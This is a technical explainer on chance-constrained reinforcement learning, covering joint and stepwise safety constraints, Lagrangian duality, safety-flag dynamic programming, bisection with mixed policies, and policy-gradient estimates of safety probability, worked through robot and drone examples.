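# Chance-constrained reinforcement learning: Lagrangian relaxation, Monte Carlo sampling and the duality gap

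## What does a chance constraint ask of a policy?

Chance-constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error, using a numerical reward to measure success. Ordinary methods maximise the average reward, regardless of risk. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad event to at most δ, where the designer chooses both the event and δ. For example, if the event is a collision and δ = 0.01, a delivery drone must learn to fly as fast as possible while keeping the probability of a collision on each flight at or below 1%.

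Safety requirements often take this form. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a limit on the probability of hitting an obstacle during an episode as a typical requirement in robotics. They trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone with a method that accepts such limits, though they acknowledge that the experiments do not meet every assumption of their theory. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, point to similar requirements in energy systems, transport and financial markets. The usual way to solve such problems is Lagrangian relaxation, which adds a penalty for failure and adjusts its size during training.

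### The decision problem

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of each next state s′. For a drone, the state might be its position and speed, and the action a motor setting. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

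A policy π is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical parameters. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, or episode, which is a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … up to a final time T. Two runs of the same policy can differ because the starting state, the transitions and the policy's choices may all be random. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the expected return V(π) is the average return over all this randomness.

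Safety enters through a safe set, the collection of states that the designer accepts: every position outside a wall, every voltage within its limits. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T \text{ all safe}\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if it meets the condition on the right. A policy's failure probability is the probability that a trajectory contains at least one unsafe state, and the policy is feasible if this probability is at most δ.

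The condition is weaker than it may sound. It averages over starting states, so a policy that never fails from 99% of starts and always fails from the remaining 1% satisfies it for δ = 0.01. It also applies only to the trained policy, so the problem as written doesn't limit the number of crashes during training. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) distinguish "learning safety", which is their aim, from "learning safely", which they leave aside. Mestres and colleagues attempt some of what "learning safely" requires. If the initial policy is safe, their analysis bounds, with high probability, how much any later policy in the training run can violate the constraint.

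### Four requirements that sound alike

The constraint above is a joint chance constraint. It applies to the whole trajectory, so a single unsafe step makes the trajectory a failure. Control engineers also call it a "mission-wide" chance constraint, as *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes.

A stepwise chance constraint requires the state at each time t to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. It does not depend on whether the unsafe moments fall in the same episode or in different ones. Paternain and colleagues point out that the joint constraint is stricter.

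The other common requirements start from a cost c(s, a) for each step, which may be any measure of damage or wear, and add the costs up along the trajectory. One can limit the probability that the total exceeds a budget d. This is the form that Lu and Yi study:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The discount factor γ < 1 gives later costs less weight and keeps the infinite sum finite. Discounting is an odd choice for accidents, and Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, drop it in their chance-constrained problem because a future threat is often as important as a present one. The joint constraint is the special case with γ = 1, a finite horizon, a cost of 1 for each unsafe state and 0 for each safe one, and a budget of zero. At δ = 0 the budget must hold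 with probability 1, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats as a separate formulation.

An expected-cost constraint limits only the average total cost. A Markov decision process with this constraint is called a constrained Markov decision process. Most of the literature on safe reinforcement learning uses expected-cost constraints, largely because they are mathematically convenient.

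The difference between joint and stepwise safety grows with the length of the task. Suppose a robot is safe with probability 0.99 at each of 20 steps, independently of the other steps. It satisfies the stepwise constraint for δ = 0.01, but the probability that all 20 steps are safe is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so nearly one episode in five contains a violation. Over 100 steps, the probability falls to about 0.37. To complete all 20 steps safely with probability 0.99, the robot would need to be safe with probability of about 0.9995 at each step, which is one twentieth of the original risk per step.

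Steps in a real task are rarely independent, since a drone that is inside a wall at one step will probably still be inside it at the next. Without independence, if each of 20 steps is safe with probability 0.99, the probability that all 20 are safe can be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99. It is 0.80 when every violation falls in a different episode, because 20 × 1% = 20% of episodes then contain one, and 0.99 when the violations at every step fall in the same 1% of episodes.

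Two hypothetical policies match these extremes exactly. Each runs for 100 episodes of 20 steps, and we treat the observed frequencies as the true ones. Policy X is safe throughout 99 episodes and unsafe at all 20 steps of the other. Policy Y is unsafe at one step in each of 20 episodes, a different step each time, and safe throughout the remaining 80.

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe steps per episode | 0.2 | 0.2 |
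| Probability of an unsafe state at any one time step | 1% | 1% |
| Probability of at least one unsafe step in the episode | 1% | 20% |
| Probability of more than 5 unsafe steps in the episode | 1% | 0% |

X and Y score the same under an expected-cost constraint and under a stepwise constraint. Under a joint constraint with δ = 0.01, X is feasible and Y fails twenty times as often as allowed. A budget of 5 unsafe steps reverses the order, because Y never exceeds it. X is clearly the better policy if a violation is a collision, but Y may be preferable if a violation is a minute in which a room is slightly too warm. In that case, the joint constraint is the wrong requirement.

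Chen and colleagues also object, more sharply, that a constraint on expected cost allows violations in every trajectory as long as their amount stays under the threshold. If the limit is an average of one unsafe step per episode, a policy may commit one violation in every episode. They give the example of autonomous driving, where even one collision is too many.

A policy that is optimal under an expected-cost constraint can still incur very different costs from one episode to the next. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows this on a small problem in which each move left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and moving right stops both. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If damage may not exceed 5 on average, one optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. Both policies earn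 5 on average, but the 5/6 probability implies that the second does no damage in one episode in six and more than 5 units in about one in three.

For tasks with a natural end, the joint constraint is usually the closest to what people mean by a safe run, and *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) argues for it on those grounds. The paper also explains why stepwise constraints are still used. Under mild assumptions, a system that runs forever under random disturbances eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1, so no policy could satisfy a joint constraint with δ below 1.

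### Where the idea comes from

Chance constraints entered operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, in the middle of the twentieth century. In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) presented them as a tool for planning over time under uncertainty and gave an industrial example. Their problem was already sequential, since they looked for optimal rules for making decisions one after another. Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) described a method that permits violations of a constraint up to specified probability limits, which is still a fair definition. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) placed the constraint on the joint probability of several random events. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) describe such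 constraints as a compromise, because enforcing a requirement for every possible value of the uncertain data may cost too much or be impossible.

Research on Markov decision processes came to similar constraints through the study of risk. Chow and colleagues trace the interest in risk-sensitive decisions to Howard and Matheson, who in 1972 replaced the average cost with an exponential measure that weighs bad outcomes more heavily, and then to work on percentiles of the cost from the 1990s onwards. A limit on a percentile is a chance constraint. For example, requiring the 99th percentile of total cost to be at most d is the same as requiring that the cost exceed d with probability at most 1%. In finance, this percentile is called value-at-risk.

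Most of that earlier work computed exact solutions for small problems, and most of it made risk the objective. Chow and colleagues wanted to constrain risk while optimizing an ordinary objective, using methods that learn from sampled trajectories. They tried their algorithms on an optimal stopping problem and a task of choosing online advertisements.

### What the constraint leaves out

A joint chance constraint classifies each trajectory as either safe or failed, regardless of how severe the failure is or how long it lasts. A brush against a wall counts the same as a fall down a staircase, and one second outside the safe set counts the same as an hour. Policy X can therefore satisfy the constraint even though its one failure in a hundred lasts for the whole episode. If the constraint instead limits how often total cost exceeds a budget d, duration and severity matter, but only up to d. Chow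 and colleagues note that value-at-risk does not quantify costs beyond its threshold, so a policy that overshoots d slightly is as acceptable as one that overshoots it by a factor of a thousand, if they do so equally often. They consider value-at-risk most useful when failure is well defined, such as a collision. For a portfolio, where the size of a rare loss matters, they recommend conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), an average over the worst outcomes.

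The constraint also doesn't depend on why a trajectory fails, so an optimal policy can choose actions that are certain to fail. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-decision example with a required safety of 25%. Doing nothing has zero cost and always ends in failure, while making an attempt has a cost of 1 and ends safely half the time. Always attempting would give a safety of 50% at a cost of 1. The optimal policy attempts with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing, which gives a safety of exactly 25% at an average cost of 0.5. The whole saving comes from episodes in which the policy does nothing, and safe episodes still have a cost of 1.

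The same thing happened in their simulations of a delivery robot that had to cross a cluttered room and reach a target with probability 0.6, where failing to arrive counted as a violation. In four layouts, the standard policy spent on average less than 1 unit of effort on failed runs and between 9 and 16 on successful ones. In most failed runs, the robot stayed near its starting point. The researchers then changed the objective so that it no longer counted the effort spent on failed runs. Failures now mostly came from attempts to pass close to obstacles, and successful runs took less effort, by about 24% in one layout and by only 1% in another.

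How much this matters depends on the task and on δ. With a required safety probability of 0.6, the policy can give up on 40% of episodes, but with 0.99 it can give up on only 1%. Some violations are also reversible. The 2026 paper gives the example of a building that reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C, where trading a little comfort for money is reasonable. It contrasts this with an airliner, where fuel left unburned because of a crash should not count as a saving.

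### Three sources of difficulty

Whether a trajectory has failed depends on its whole history. A robot that hit a wall at step 4 may be in a safe position at step 15, and that position does not show the earlier collision. Yet the best next action can depend on whether the collision happened. If the robot has not hit anything, caution can still prevent a failure. After a collision, the episode counts as a failure whatever happens next, so further caution may reduce reward and can no longer help to satisfy the constraint. Dynamic programming, the standard way of solving a Markov decision process with known transition probabilities, works backwards from the last step and finds the best action for each state. It needs a state that contains everything relevant to the rest of the problem, but the ordinary state leaves out whether a violation has already occurred. Schmid and colleagues (2023) identify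 this link across time as the one difficulty peculiar to joint constraints, and conclude that the best policies may need both memory and randomness.

The failure probability is also unknown in most applications. Paternain and colleagues observe that when the transition probabilities are unknown, one can only estimate it from experience. Even with a full model, calculating it may be infeasible. Nemirovski and Shapiro warn that Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random trials) can be the only way to check a chance constraint, and that it takes too much computation when the allowed risk is small. A small failure probability is hard to estimate from a limited number of episodes. A policy with a true failure probability of 2% has about a 40% chance of failing at most once in 100 episodes, so it would often appear to meet a 1% limit. Any such check therefore needs a confidence level separate from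 δ. Lu and Yi point out that episodes collected to test one policy do not directly certify another, which is a problem for a training procedure that changes the policy thousands of times.

The third difficulty is that the set of feasible policies, those that satisfy the chance constraint, is generally not convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because a line from one tip to the other crosses the gap. On an evenly sloping field, a walker who keeps climbing inside a disc-shaped fence ends at the highest point. If the fence is a crescent, the walker can get stuck at the tip of one horn, where every permitted step leads down, even though the other horn reaches higher. Methods that improve a policy by small steps face the same risk when the feasible set is not convex.

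Suppose a drone is flying towards a pillar and its policy has a single parameter, its heading. Headings twenty degrees to the left and right are both safe, but their average is straight ahead, into the pillar, so the set of safe headings is not convex. Chance constraints can also produce a non-convex feasible set in problems without obstacles. Nemirovski and Shapiro note that this can happen even when every function in the problem is affine. Certain problems with normally distributed uncertainty are among the exceptions, but Nemirovski and Shapiro call the combination of a convex set and an easily computed probability a "rare commodity".

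Expected-cost constraints avoid much of this. An expected cost is a weighted sum of how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state. Lu and Yi recall that when the transition probabilities are known, the whole problem then becomes a linear program, a well-understood type of convex problem. The failure probability can't be written as such a sum. In the table, policies X and Y spend the same average time in unsafe states, but Y fails twenty times as often.

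However, convexity depends on how two policies are combined. Instead of averaging the headings, the designer could toss a coin before take-off and let the drone follow the chosen route to the end. If each route has a failure probability of at most δ, so does the random choice between them, and its expected return is the average of the two routes' expected returns. This is a mixed policy, meaning one drawn at random from several before the trajectory starts. Schmid and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that the pairs of expected cost and safety attainable by mixed policies form a convex set, even when the pairs attainable without randomisation do not.

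## How does Lagrangian relaxation turn the constraint into a price?

Lagrangian relaxation replaces the chance constraint with a reward for safety in the objective. The reward is the safety probability multiplied by the Lagrange multiplier, λ ≥ 0. The multiplier acts as a price, so at λ = 40, one extra percentage point of safety probability is worth 0.4 units of return. For a fixed λ, this leaves a single quantity to maximise. The designer then searches for the λ at which the best policy just satisfies the original constraint.

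### The Lagrangian and the bound it gives

Let S(π) be the safety probability of a policy π, meaning the probability that every state of a trajectory is safe. The Lagrangian is the expected return plus the price times the safety margin:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(S(\pi)-(1-\delta)\big).$$

A policy that is safer than required gains from the second term, and a policy that falls short loses. The dual function is the highest value that any policy reaches at a given price:

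$$d(\lambda)=\max_{\pi}\,L(\pi,\lambda).$$

If π is feasible, its safety margin is zero or more, so for every λ ≥ 0

$$V(\pi)\;\le\; V(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(S(\pi)-(1-\delta)\big)\;=\;L(\pi,\lambda)\;\le\; d(\lambda).$$

For any price λ ≥ 0, no feasible policy can have an expected return above d(λ). This result is called weak duality. Each d(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the constrained optimum V\*, the highest expected return of any feasible policy. The dual value D is the lowest of these bounds. The duality gap is D − V\*, with both values taken over the same set of policies. The gap is never negative, and strong duality holds when it is zero.

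Much of the literature minimises cost instead of maximising reward, which reverses the inequality, so the dual value is at most the constrained optimum. The appendix to the 2023 paper by Schmid and colleagues prints this inequality the wrong way round. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, by Cordiano, He and De Schutter, also minimises cost and states it correctly.

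For example, suppose the required safety is 0.90 and only two policies are available. Policy A earns 10 on average with a safety of 0.80, and policy C earns 2 with a safety of 1.00. Their Lagrangians are 10 − 0.1λ and 2 + 0.1λ.

| Price λ | Lagrangian of A | Lagrangian of C | Dual function d(λ) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 | A |
| 20 | 8 | 4 | 8 | A |
| 40 | 6 | 6 | 6 | A and C tie |
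| 60 | 4 | 8 | 8 | C |
| 80 | 2 | 10 | 10 | C |

The dual value is 6, at λ = 40. If the designer has to pick one of the two policies, only C is feasible. It earns 2, so the duality gap is 4. If mixed policies are allowed, tossing a fair coin before the episode to choose between A and C earns 6 on average with a safety of exactly 0.90, so the gap is zero. But the 0.90 is an average over the toss, and if the coin picks A, the failure probability in that episode is 20%.

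Policies A and C tie at a price of 40 because A earns 8 more per episode than C and fails in 20 more episodes out of 100, so each additional failure brings in 8/0.2 = 40 units. A is preferable to C only when the price of a failure is below 40.

Searching for the right price is easy even when the set of feasible policies is not convex. Each policy's Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, and the maximum of any collection of straight lines is a convex function, so d(λ) has no misleading local minima. A higher price also never leads to a less safe policy. Let π be optimal at λ and π′ at a higher price λ′. Then

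$$V(\pi)+\lambda S(\pi)\ge V(\pi')+\lambda S(\pi'),\qquad V(\pi')+\lambda' S(\pi')\ge V(\pi)+\lambda' S(\pi).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(S(π′) − S(π)) ≥ 0, so π′ is at least as safe as π. The first inequality then implies that the return of π′ is no higher than that of π. If a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian for some λ has a safety of exactly 1 − δ, it also solves the constrained problem, because any feasible policy with a higher return would also have a higher Lagrangian. In the example, no single policy meets this condition, so the coin is needed.

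### Why the recursion needs a safety flag

All of this assumes that someone can find the best policy for a fixed price. The quantity to maximise is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\;+\;\lambda\prod_{t=0}^{T}\mathbf 1\{s_t\text{ safe}\}\Big],$$

where each indicator **1** is 1 if the state is safe and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 only if every state is safe. Dynamic programming can handle either part alone. For the return, it adds each step's reward to the value of what follows. For the safety probability, it multiplies by zero in every unsafe state. The sum of the two parts is the problem, because the reward λ depends on past violations, which the ordinary state leaves out.

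Suppose a robot has one move left and the multiplier λ is 40. A careful move earns nothing and is certainly safe, while a fast move earns 1 and hits a wall with probability 0.1. If the robot has not hit anything so far, the careful move is worth 40 and the fast one is worth 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 37. If it has already hit something, it has lost the λ, so the careful move is worth 0 and the fast one is worth 1. The best move differs between the two cases even though the robot is in the same position at the same time, so a recursion over positions can store the right answer for only one of them.

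Schmid and colleagues repair this with a single extra bit. The safety flag b starts at 1 if the first state is safe, and drops to 0 for good at the first violation:

$$b_0=\mathbf 1\{s_0\text{ safe}\},\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t\cdot\mathbf 1\{s_{t+1}\text{ safe}\}.$$

At the end of the episode, b equals the product of all the indicators, so its expected value is the safety probability. Once the flag is part of the state, λ becomes an ordinary reward that the policy receives once, at the last step, if the flag is still 1. The backward recursion is

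$$J_T(s,b)=\max_a r(s,a)+\lambda b,$$

$$J_t(s,b)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,J_{t+1}\big(s',\,b\cdot\mathbf 1\{s'\text{ safe}\}\big)\Big].$$

Averaging J₀ over the starting states and subtracting λ(1 − δ) gives the dual function d(λ). For a fixed λ, taking the maximising action for each combination of state, flag and time gives an optimal policy. This policy needs no randomness and only one bit of memory, the flag.

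The flag adds little computation. It at most doubles the number of states, and half of the work is the same for every λ. When the flag is 0, the recursion maximises only the remaining return, so this part is calculated once and later runs cover only the safe states, where the flag is 1. A 2022 proposal by Wang and Gros also restored the Markov property, but it added an entire function to the state, which Schmid and colleagues consider too hard to compute with. They compare their flag to a standard construction in computer science, in which an automaton runs alongside the process and tracks whether it has met a specification.

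### Targets, budgets and tasks without an end

Other constraints need a different kind of memory. In a reach-avoid task, such as the delivery robot's, a run succeeds only if the robot reaches a target and touches nothing unsafe on the way. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, use a three-valued flag. It is 1 while the robot is safe and still on its way, 2 after it has arrived, and 0 after a violation. Both 0 and 2 are permanent. Only a run that ends with flag 2 receives λ, so a robot that is still travelling safely when time runs out has failed. An unsafe state after arrival doesn't count as a violation, so a designer who cares about the return trip has to include it in the definition of the target or the safe set.

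If the constraint limits the probability that total cost exceeds a budget d, one bit is not enough, because the best action can depend on how much of the budget is left. Chow and colleagues add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d and changes with each step's cost:

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by γ converts the remaining budget into the next step's units. With a budget of 10, γ = 0.9 and a first cost of 1, 9 units remain. Costs at the next step are weighted by 0.9, so those 9 units cover 10 units of cost there. The update rule is then the same at every step, and the sign of z at the end shows whether the total stayed within the budget. Chow and colleagues count a run that uses exactly the whole budget as a failure, whereas the budget constraint in the previous section allows it. They developed this state for conditional value-at-risk, where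 the starting value of z is also optimised, and then extended the approach to chance constraints.

The extra state can be much larger than a flag. With undiscounted costs in whole units and a budget of 5, it needs seven values (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and "exceeded"). If costs can take any value, the designer has to round them to a grid. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also stores the cost so far, and uses it for expected-cost, chance and conditional value-at-risk constraints. It subtracts a penalty from the reward when a trajectory breaks the constraint, whereas a Lagrangian penalizes the expected violation. The argument is that an exact running total helps a learning algorithm tell which actions caused a violation. In the paper's own benchmarks, the method beat leading alternatives on expected return, constraint enforcement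 or both.

A task with no last step has no moment at which to pay λ. Cordiano, He and De Schutter therefore charge for the first violation when it happens. They keep the safety flag and add a second binary variable:

$$\psi_{t+1}=b_t-b_{t+1},$$

with ψ₀ = 1 if the starting state is already unsafe. The flag falls from 1 to 0 at most once, so ψ equals 1 at the first violation and 0 at all other times. Its sum over the whole trajectory is 1 if a violation ever occurs and 0 otherwise, and the chance constraint becomes

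$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\psi_t\Big]\;\le\;\delta .$$

This is an expected-cost constraint, because the failure probability is a sum over visits to the enlarged states, though not over visits to ordinary states, as we saw with policies X and Y. Much of the theory of expected-cost constraints therefore applies to chance constraints, provided the policy takes the flag as an input.

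Cordiano, He and De Schutter need an extra variable, the current discount γᵗ, because they discount rewards but not violations. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at step 50 adds about 0.005 to the return, while a first violation at step 50 still incurs the full penalty λ. The best action in a given state can therefore change with time, usually becoming more cautious. Including γᵗ as a variable lets a single rule cover all times.

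An infinite task can satisfy the constraint only if the probability of a first violation at step t shrinks quickly enough for the sum over all steps to stay below δ. Under constant random disturbances it usually doesn't (see the previous section). But Cordiano, He and De Schutter point out that if the disturbances scale with the system's distance from its resting point, or fade over time, the system can settle down and the sum can stay small, even though the disturbances are unbounded.

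### Finding the price

Once they have the recursion, Schmid and colleagues search for the price by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain it. Before doing so, they check for two easy cases. They first compute the policy that maximises return, ignoring safety. If that policy is already safe enough, the price is zero. They also compute the safest possible policy, and if its probability of staying safe is below 1 − δ, the problem has no solution.

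In all other cases the search starts with λ = 0 as the lower end and

$$\lambda_{\text{high}}=\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\text{safest}}}{S_{\max}-(1-\delta)}$$

as the upper end, provided that the safest policy is strictly safer than required. Here V_max is the highest return without a constraint, and V_safest and S_max are the return and safety of the safest policy. At this price, an infeasible policy loses more through its lower safety than it could gain in return. For A and C the formula gives (10 − 2)/(1.00 − 0.90) = 80.

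Each step takes the midpoint of the interval, runs the backward recursion at that price and calculates the safety of the resulting policy. If the policy isn't safe enough, the midpoint becomes the new lower end, and otherwise the new upper end. At any stage the designer therefore holds two policies: π_low, which earns more but is not safe enough, and π_high, which is safe enough but earns less. A biased coin combines them. It selects π_high with probability

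$$p=\frac{(1-\delta)-S_{\text{low}}}{S_{\text{high}}-S_{\text{low}}},$$

which makes the average safety exactly 1 − δ. For A and C, p = (0.90 − 0.80)/(1.00 − 0.80) = 0.5, the fair coin from before.

Weak duality shows how far this mixture can be from the optimum. The constrained optimum is at most d(λ) at each end of the interval, so it is also at most the average of the two bounds with weights 1 − p and p. Working out that average and subtracting the return of the mixture leaves

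$$V^{*}-V_{\text{mix}}\;\le\;p(1-p)\,(\lambda_{\text{high}}-\lambda_{\text{low}})\,(S_{\text{high}}-S_{\text{low}}).$$

Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4 and the difference in safety is at most 1, the loss after M steps is at most a quarter of the initial interval divided by 2ᴹ. Schmid and colleagues credit this bound to a 2015 report by Pfeiffer. In the example, the initial interval is 80, so the loss is at most 20 before the first step and less than 0.01 after 11 steps. The more detailed formula gives a tighter initial bound of 0.5 × 0.5 × 80 × 0.2 = 4. The true loss is zero because the first mixture happens to be optimal, but the algorithm can't verify this until the bound has shrunk. In one of Schmid and colleagues' tests, 20 steps were enough to bring the bound below one millionth.

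Bisection is guaranteed to reach the exact optimum only in the limit. In the 2024 paper, Schmid and colleagues replace it with a sequence of two linear programs. The price enters the final step of the recursion linearly, so a linear program can solve for the price and the values J together. The designer then needs to mix only two of the policies that are optimal at that price, the one with the lowest cost and the safest one. The answer is exact if the sets of states and actions are finite. For continuous sets, the linear program allows approximations built from a limited set of functions, which generally scale better than a grid.

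Both methods end with a mixed policy. Cordiano, He and De Schutter instead claim, in one of their propositions, that their algorithm converges to a single deterministic policy that is both feasible and optimal. The algorithm raises the price in proportion to the excess failure probability and lowers it when the policy is safer than required. The proof assumes that the failure probabilities of successive policies approach a limit, which need not happen when policies tie. With A and C, the price settles near 40 while the best policy keeps switching between A, which fails 20% of the time, and C, which never fails. At exactly 40, the algorithm may return either one, but A is not feasible and C earns only 2, compared with 6 for the coin toss. The result looks sound for problems in which the best policy changes smoothly with the price, but it doesn't remove the need for mixing in general.

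### Failing on purpose

The recursion also shows that an optimal policy ignores the safe set after a violation, because only the return counts once the flag is 0. A robot that has touched one obstacle will drive through the next if that is the quickest route.

Even before any violation, the same recursion may make a deliberate violation the better choice. Suppose the price is 40 and a robot has two routes. The permitted detour earns 5 and stays safe with probability 0.95, so it is worth 5 + 0.95 × 40 = 43. A shortcut through the forbidden zone is certain to violate the constraint but earns 45, which is more. Violating the constraint also becomes more attractive when the robot is already unlikely to stay safe. If the detour were safe with probability only 0.3, it would be worth 17, and a forbidden shortcut that earned 18 would be better.

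When the duality gap is zero, the policies that solve the original constrained problem also behave this way, so the relaxation is not at fault. The constraint permits a share δ of failures, and the objective favors using that share where it adds the most reward. In the one-decision example of the previous section, doing nothing and making an attempt tie at a price of 2, which is why the optimal policy mixes them. Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications. They compare the effect with a known problem in reinforcement learning, where a short-sighted agent pursues quick rewards early in training and harms its later performance. More training fixes that problem, but here even the optimal policy may violate the constraint intentionally.

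Schmid and colleagues consider the standard formulation suitable for tasks that repeatedly restart from the same state and in which the constraint no longer matters once it has been broken. A drone that can crash only once per flight meets the second condition, since there is little left to protect after the crash, but a warehouse robot that can hit several people does not. A designer could restart the count after each violation or penalize every unsafe step, but either change defines a different problem, and they warn that a penalty per step doesn't necessarily produce sensible behaviour either.

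The 2026 paper on safe-optimal control changes the objective instead. It attaches a weight a(h) between 0 and 1 to every trajectory h and uses the weight in both the cost and the constraint:

$$\min_{\pi,\,a}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[a(h)\,C(h)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[a(h)\,\mathbf 1\{h\text{ safe}\}\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta ,$$

where C(h) is the total cost of the trajectory. If every weight is 1, this is the standard problem. An unsafe trajectory contributes nothing to the constraint, so the best weight for it is 0, and its cost then drops out as well. A cheap failure no longer lowers the average.

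If the objective ignored the cost of failed runs and counted every safe run in full, a policy could remove a high-cost run from its average by crashing at the end. The weight prevents this by letting the optimiser discard high-cost safe runs too. A discarded run counts neither towards the cost nor towards the required safety, so a crash adds no further benefit. At a fixed price λ, the best rule keeps a run if it is safe and its cost is below λ. Schmid and colleagues' derivation gives a lower threshold, λ multiplied by the permitted failure probability, but their constraint and the version of the problem they solve both imply λ itself.

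The rule requires adding the cost so far to the state, alongside the record of any violation. After the last step, the policy takes one more action, which is to keep or discard the run. The enlarged problem is still a constrained Markov decision process, so the same recursion and bisection apply, but they take longer to compute. For a robot on a flat surface, the grid had 50 × 50 positions and 225 cost levels, or more than half a million cells, and the recursion took 80 to 110 seconds for each price.

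In one simulated layout, the robot could go through a narrow slit or take a longer route around it, and raising the price λ improved its safety unevenly. It reached the target safely in 46% of 1,000 runs at λ = 14, 47% at 16, 64% at 18 and 96% at 20. The average cost of successful runs rose from 12.41 at λ = 14 to 16.99 at λ = 20, as the robot switched from the slit to the longer route.

In the same layout, the standard formulation behaved differently. As the required safety rose, the average cost of all runs rose in a straight line, while the cost of successful runs stayed the same. Accepting more risk didn't lower the cost of any journey and only changed how many runs stayed at the start. Choosing at random between going and staying would produce the same pattern. The new objective removes this pattern, but it has a drawback if the cost of failed runs matters. With a required safety of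 0.6, the average cost of all runs was higher in each of the four layouts. In the simplest one, it rose from 9.84 to 12.53, mainly because failed runs cost 6.85 instead of 0.96.

The new objective also gives no reason to avoid a crash once the running cost has passed λ, so policies with different levels of safety can be equally good. In the one-decision example, always making an attempt and keeping half of the successes scores the same as attempting half the time and keeping every success, although the first policy is safe in 50% of episodes and the second in 25%. Schmid and colleagues therefore add a second optimisation, which selects the safest policy among those with the lowest cost. In their simulations with more than a few steps, they found no measurable ambiguity of this kind, because random disturbances nearly always left some chance of finishing safely at low cost.

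## How is such a policy trained from sampled trajectories?

The recursion in the previous section requires the transition probabilities and has to visit every state. If the probabilities are unknown, or the policy is a neural network, the designer works from sampled trajectories instead. A training program runs the policy, estimates the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to the policy's parameters θ, and moves θ a short way along it. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction that raises the Lagrangian fastest. Formulas for the gradient of the expected return have existed for decades, so what remains is to find the gradient of the safety probability S(θ).

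### The gradient of the safety probability

Let G be 1 if every state of a trajectory is safe and 0 otherwise, so that S(θ) is the average of G. The probability of a particular trajectory τ is

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where μ is the distribution of starting states. S(θ) is the sum of G(τ) p_θ(τ) over all trajectories. Changing θ doesn't change whether a given trajectory is safe, only how likely it is, so the derivative applies to p_θ alone. For any positive function, ∇p = p ∇log p. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for μ and P vanish because they do not contain θ. This leaves

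$$\nabla S(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\,G\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The vector ∇log π(a | s) is called the score of an action, and moving θ along it makes that action more likely. To estimate the gradient, the program runs the policy, adds up the scores of the actions, and multiplies the sum by G. This requires no model of the environment. G can jump from 1 to 0 at the edge of the safe set, because the estimate doesn't require its derivative. But the policy has to be random, since a deterministic policy has no score.

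Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) derived this formula in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and described it as, to their knowledge, the first explicit gradient for such a constraint. That claim seems too strong, because Chow and colleagues had already based a training algorithm on an unbiased gradient estimate from sampled trajectories. Their algorithm handles limits on the probability of a high total cost, and the joint constraint is one such limit.

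### How credit for safety differs from credit for reward

The ordinary policy gradient has a similar form:

$$\nabla V(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad R_t=\sum_{u=t}^{T}r(s_u,a_u).$$

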